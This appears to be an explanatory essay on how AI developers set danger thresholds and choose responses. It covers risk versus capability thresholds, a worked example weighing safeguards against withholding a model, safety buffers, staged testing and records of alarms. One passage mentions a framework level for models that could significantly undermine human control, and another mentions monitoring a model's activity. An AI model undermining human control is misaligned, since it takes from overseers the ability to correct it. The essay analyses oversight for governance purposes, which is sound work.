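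Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor indicator of danger. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with that law, the lead drafters say they had only five to 15 companies in mind when writing it. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. Since most of those will be well behind the most capable models, a fixed compute threshold will raise more false alarms over time. Koessler and colleagues would use a compute threshold only to decide which models need a closer look.

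Risk thresholds are common in other industries. In US aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For each year a plant operates, British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

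The main argument for thinking in terms of risk is that it applies one standard to different dangers. A developer that sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately may accidentally tolerate far more expected harm from one than from the other. Choosing a limit beforehand also makes it harder to excuse a risk after measuring it. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster, not how likely that was. Ignoring the likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict.

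The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers. A company that must stay below a risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

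This compromise seems right, partly because outsiders have time to examine a risk model, instead of arguing over a new estimate days before each release. Someone must still choose the acceptable risk, and other industries don't share a standard. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A risk limit can also leave out the downsides of the response, which the action probability includes.

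### From a harm to a score

The table sets out a procedure, with invented numbers for a developer that is worried about biological weapons.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Name the harm and the possible responses | A novice makes a known biological weapon with the model's help. The developer can add safeguards or withhold the model |
| Estimate the loss, and what each response costs and prevents | The average loss from a dangerous model is 10,000 units. Safeguards cost 20 and prevent 60% of it. Withholding costs 1,000 and prevents 95% |
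| Estimate the base rate | 2% of such models are dangerous |
| Estimate the test's discrimination | Safe models average 40 points and dangerous ones 70, with a standard deviation of 10 (d′ = 3) |
| Calculate the action probabilities | 0.33% for safeguards, 28% for withholding |
| Convert them into scores | 49 for safeguards, 65 for withholding |

Defining the harm takes some care, because official definitions differ widely. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Laws in California and New York start at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The form of the definition matters too. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the extra harm that would result, so the same model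 could cross one and not the other.

To estimate the loss, Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. That baseline is uncertain. One estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. Most of the other numbers in their hacking model are their own illustrative guesses. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

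The loss also depends on how the developer releases the model. People who can download a model can remove its safeguards and connect it to other tools, so the developer needs a separate estimate of the loss for a downloadable release.

To estimate the base rate, a developer can start with how far its last model fell short of the capability threshold and how much the new one has improved. The EU code already asks companies to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. If a company gives its next release a 10% chance of exceeding that tier, that 10% is a base rate.

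To estimate discrimination (d′), the developer can retest old models with better methods, or hide a harmless skill in a model and see whether testers find it, as described earlier. If it has done neither, it should repeat the calculation with a pessimistic d′ and see whether its decision changes.

### Choosing between safeguards and withholding

Safeguards in the example cost 20 units and prevent 60% of a 10,000-unit loss. They are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above

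20 / (0.60 × 10,000) = 0.33%

The developer should compare withholding with safeguards rather than with doing nothing. Withholding costs 980 units more than safeguards and prevents another 35% of the loss, so it is the better choice only above

(1,000 − 20) / [(0.95 − 0.60) × 10,000] = 980 / 3,500 = 28%

The next table gives the expected total cost of each choice, including the harm it fails to prevent.

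| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release freely | Add safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 24 | 1,001 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 1,005 |
| 5% | 500 | 220 | 1,025 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 620 | 1,075 |
| 28% | 2,800 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 1,620 | 1,200 |

At 5%, the developer should add safeguards and release the model. At 15%, a developer who compared only withholding the model with releasing it freely would withhold it, which costs nearly twice as much as adding safeguards.

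Suppose the developer knows only that the loss is between 1,000 and 100,000 units. Safeguards then become worthwhile at some probability between 0.03% and 3.3%, so a 5% chance of danger justifies them across the whole range. If the loss is 1,000, withholding is never the better choice, but if the loss is 100,000, it is better above a 2.8% chance of danger. At a 5% chance, withholding becomes the better choice when the loss reaches 56,000. The developer's staff can therefore agree on safeguards immediately and only need to discuss whether the loss could be that large.

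Better safeguards weaken the case for withholding. If they prevented 90% of the loss at the same cost, withholding would never be worthwhile in this example. A third option, releasing the model only to vetted users, would also weaken the case. If it cost 150 units and prevented 85% of the loss, it would be better than ordinary safeguards above a threshold of 5.2%, and withholding would be better still only above a threshold of 85%.

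The formula derived earlier converts the two probabilities into scores. With a 2% base rate and a d′ of 3, the developer should add safeguards at 49 points and withhold the model at 65. About 98% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones score at least 49, while 70% of dangerous models and 0.6% of safe ones score at least 65. A model that scores about 58 has a 5% chance of being dangerous.

These cut-offs are fairly stable across base rates from 0.5% to 5%. The cut-off for safeguards stays between 46 and 54, and the cut-off for withholding between 62 and 69. The quality of the test matters more than the base rate. With a d′ of 1, the developer would add safeguards to about 90% of safe models. It would withhold fewer than 1% of dangerous ones, because no plausible score would be strong enough evidence for withholding.

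OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August 2026 was a graded response of this kind. The company tightened security and extended its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. Other work continued once it met the new rules.

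### Triggering early

A model can become more dangerous after a test, so developers may use a safety buffer, which means setting the alarm to go off at a lower level of ability than the level at which the danger begins.

Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, its tests were supposed to trigger early enough that the company could increase a model's effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) about sixfold before the model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish" this sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because it couldn't make confident predictions with its methods. It considered the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving smoothly, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

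The same update lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to give testers time to do better work. A longer interval needs a larger buffer. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would roughly triple in six months, well within a sixfold buffer. If it grew fortyfold a year, six months of growth would use up the whole buffer. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, centres on regular risk reports and a safety roadmap.

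Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds meant to trigger when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for the level at which a model could pose severe danger, before the model's next full assessment. The company then studies how close the model is to that level and plans a response. It may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is too fast for the existing buffer between the two.

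The framework also lets the company update an alert threshold that a model has just reached, provided the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable if the alarm was false, because a test that harmless models routinely trigger needs a new threshold. But a developer could also use this rule to get rid of an inconvenient alarm. Outsiders could more easily tell which had happened if the company published the old threshold, the new one and the evidence for the change.

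Companies that sign the EU code must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, errors in the assessment (such as weak elicitation), and people getting around the safeguards. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but sets no number. Each company must describe its margin in a report to the EU's AI Office before releasing the model.

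*AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from the American testing organisation METR, has the developer publish two scores for each danger. The developer is confident that a model scoring below the lower one is not dangerous. The higher one is its best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. The gap between the scores is the buffer, so anyone can see its size and check it against later models.

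A safety buffer increases false alarms unless it corrects a known error. If testers underestimate every model by exactly five points, lowering the cut-off by five points only cancels that error. If the error varies and the developer lowers the cut-off from 49 to 44 to be safe, the share of safe models that score above it rises from 18% to 35%.

Developers can also count the same caution several times. If one team triples its estimate of the base rate to be safe, another triples the loss, and a third adds a margin to the test equivalent to another tripling, the alarm becomes about 27 times as sensitive as their best estimates justify. In the example, the cut-off would fall to about 38 points, and 58% of safe models would get safeguards. It is better for each team to give its best estimate and for the developer to add one margin at the end, with a stated reason.

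### When one step is missing

In June 2026, Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for new biological weapons drew the objection that such thresholds favour a finding of "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest. The threshold describes an end state, so a developer can show that a model has crossed it only with evidence about the whole process of developing a weapon, which nobody can ethically test. One missing or doubtful step is enough to show that the model has not crossed it.

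A developer that clears every model that fails at least one step can miss many capable models if its tests are unreliable. Suppose making a weapon takes five steps, and the test of each step wrongly fails a capable model 10% of the time. If those errors are independent, a model that can do all five steps will still fail at least one test 41% of the time, and the developer will wrongly clear it. With ten steps, this rises to 65%.

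A model can also be dangerous without helping at every stage of an attack, because attackers have skills of their own. Its inability to help with a stage is reassuring only if attackers would struggle with that stage themselves. Anterola and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its stages. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of five stages, about 3% of attempts succeed. A model that raises only three of the stages to 90% raises the total to 18%. But if one of the other two stages works only once in 1,000 tries, the total can't exceed 0.1%, however much the model helps with the rest.

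Contrary to the objection, describing an end state does not necessarily make a threshold flawed. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also describes an end state, but the company assumes by default that a model has crossed it. Clearing a model because it failed one step can also be sound if the test is easy enough, as with OpenAI's canary thresholds for hacking.

The proposed remedy keeps the end-state thresholds as red lines and adds intermediate warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level. Partial evidence could then justify partial precautions, as it does in the worked example, and outsiders could see why a developer had acted.

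More levels, like more tests, also create more chances for a false alarm. Removing one bottleneck may not matter if another remains. The proposal doesn't specify the levels, which is the hardest part. An intermediate level is useful only if it changes how the developer responds, so a developer with two possible responses has little use for six levels.

Google DeepMind added something similar in April 2026, Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its critical levels and lead to milder precautions. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". It requires less harm than the critical level, whereas the June proposal would recognise partial progress toward the same harm. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI welcomes the new levels but notes that the framework doesn't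 explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Another level applies when the company can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. The researcher finds this vague too, because it is unclear which tests would decide whether the level applies.

The distance between threshold levels should depend on the responses they trigger, so no single ratio will suit every developer. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 comparison of company policies and British government guidance, tentatively suggested placing a lower threshold at a hundredth of the risk of the higher one. The two action probabilities in the worked example happen to differ by a factor of 84, but adding vetted access as a third option would make each gap about 16-fold.

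### Cheap tests first

Most frameworks start with tests that need few resources and save the more demanding ones for models that look worrying. The EU code lets companies use lighter tests at set points during development. Under METR's template for developers behind the leading companies, models that score well below human experts and earlier leading models on a few standard benchmarks need no further tests for the time being.

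Suppose a cheap test catches 99% of dangerous models and flags 30% of safe ones. An expensive second test catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 5% of safe ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share of true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on the cheap test | 198 | 2,940 | 6% |
| Positive on both tests | 178 | 147 | 55% |

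Confirmation removes nearly all the false alarms but misses another 20 dangerous models. With the costs from the worked example, waiting for confirmation before adding safeguards would be a mistake even if the second test were free, because it would save about 56,000 units of needless safeguards but lose about 118,000 units of protection. Confirmation is worthwhile before withholding a model. Compared with adding safeguards, it would avoid about 2.7 million units of needless cost and lose about 50,000 units of protection.

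The developer should therefore add safeguards after the cheap test and wait for the second test before withholding a model. It should also keep the safeguards on models that the second test clears, since each still has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous. This stops working once the cheap test saturates, because every model then needs the costly second test.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is weak, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. METR's template puts it on the developer. To clear a model, the developer must find a task that any dangerous model could do and show that the model can't do it, even after a serious effort to make it succeed, which may include extra training. If the developer can't show this, it must add the necessary protections or stop development until it can.

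The worked example suggests a more flexible rule, in which the burden of proof depends on the response being considered. If a test is uninformative, the probability of danger stays at the 2% base rate. This is above the action probability for safeguards but below the one for withholding, so the developer should add safeguards unless it finds good evidence of safety, and release the model unless it finds good evidence of danger. Requiring proof of safety before every release would be right only if danger were much more likely or withholding had much smaller downsides.

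### Fixed triggers and review dates

A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can justify almost any decision. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this, but can force a bad decision if the test is flawed. OpenAI's committee can depart from the preset thresholds, which works best if it has to explain each departure publicly.

A single fixed cut-off also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows a remedy from bank regulation, where riskier banks have to hold more capital. Safety requirements would rise gradually with measures of a model's power, reach and reliability. If a model also crossed a danger threshold announced in advance, controls would tighten at once, even if those measures did not yet reflect the danger. A sensible addition would be to let alarms tighten the rules automatically but require a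 review before anyone relaxes them.

Alarms also need an end date. METR's template calls for new tests at least every six months and whenever effective training compute has grown fourfold. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and the EU code requires a similar review every 12 months, or sooner if something important changes. These reviews update the rules, but a company can pass every one of them and still keep an old precaution without new evidence.

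The EU code calls for a company to state the conditions under which its reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. A developer that names a result that would end an alarm could also set a date to review the evidence. If there is no new evidence by then, narrow safeguards can reasonably continue, but a burdensome restriction should lapse unless someone makes a fresh case for it, because otherwise it could stay in force indefinitely through inaction.

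### Outside checks and a record of alarms

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that favour the company, but they take time and need access to sensitive material. The EU code requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, in many cases including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The GovAI reviewer criticises Google DeepMind for not saying when it would involve outsiders or what they would see.

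Testers' access matters as much as their independence. Mehta suggests counting one hour of testing with full access to a model's internals as five hours with only its public interface. The ratio is a placeholder, but a report of 1,000 outside testing hours means little if nobody knows what the testers could examine.

Companies could also publish a record of their alarms. Each entry would give the date, the test result, the estimated probability of danger, the response and its cost, and later evidence about whether the alarm was true, false or still unverified. The record should include models that did not trigger an alarm, because a list of alarms omits any dangerous models that the test missed. Companies following the EU code already have to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they choose a safety margin, and they could use this record to do so.

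It would take years to learn much from one company's record of alarms. A run of 50 false alarms, for example, is only about five times as likely if 2% of such alarms are true as if 5% are. Companies would learn faster by pooling their records, but they would need common definitions first. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared way of measuring each danger and a minimum threshold for all companies, which any company could make stricter.

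Publishing detailed entries could help attackers or prompt rivals to speed up. A regulator could therefore receive each entry immediately but publish most of it only after companies had fixed the weaknesses it described.
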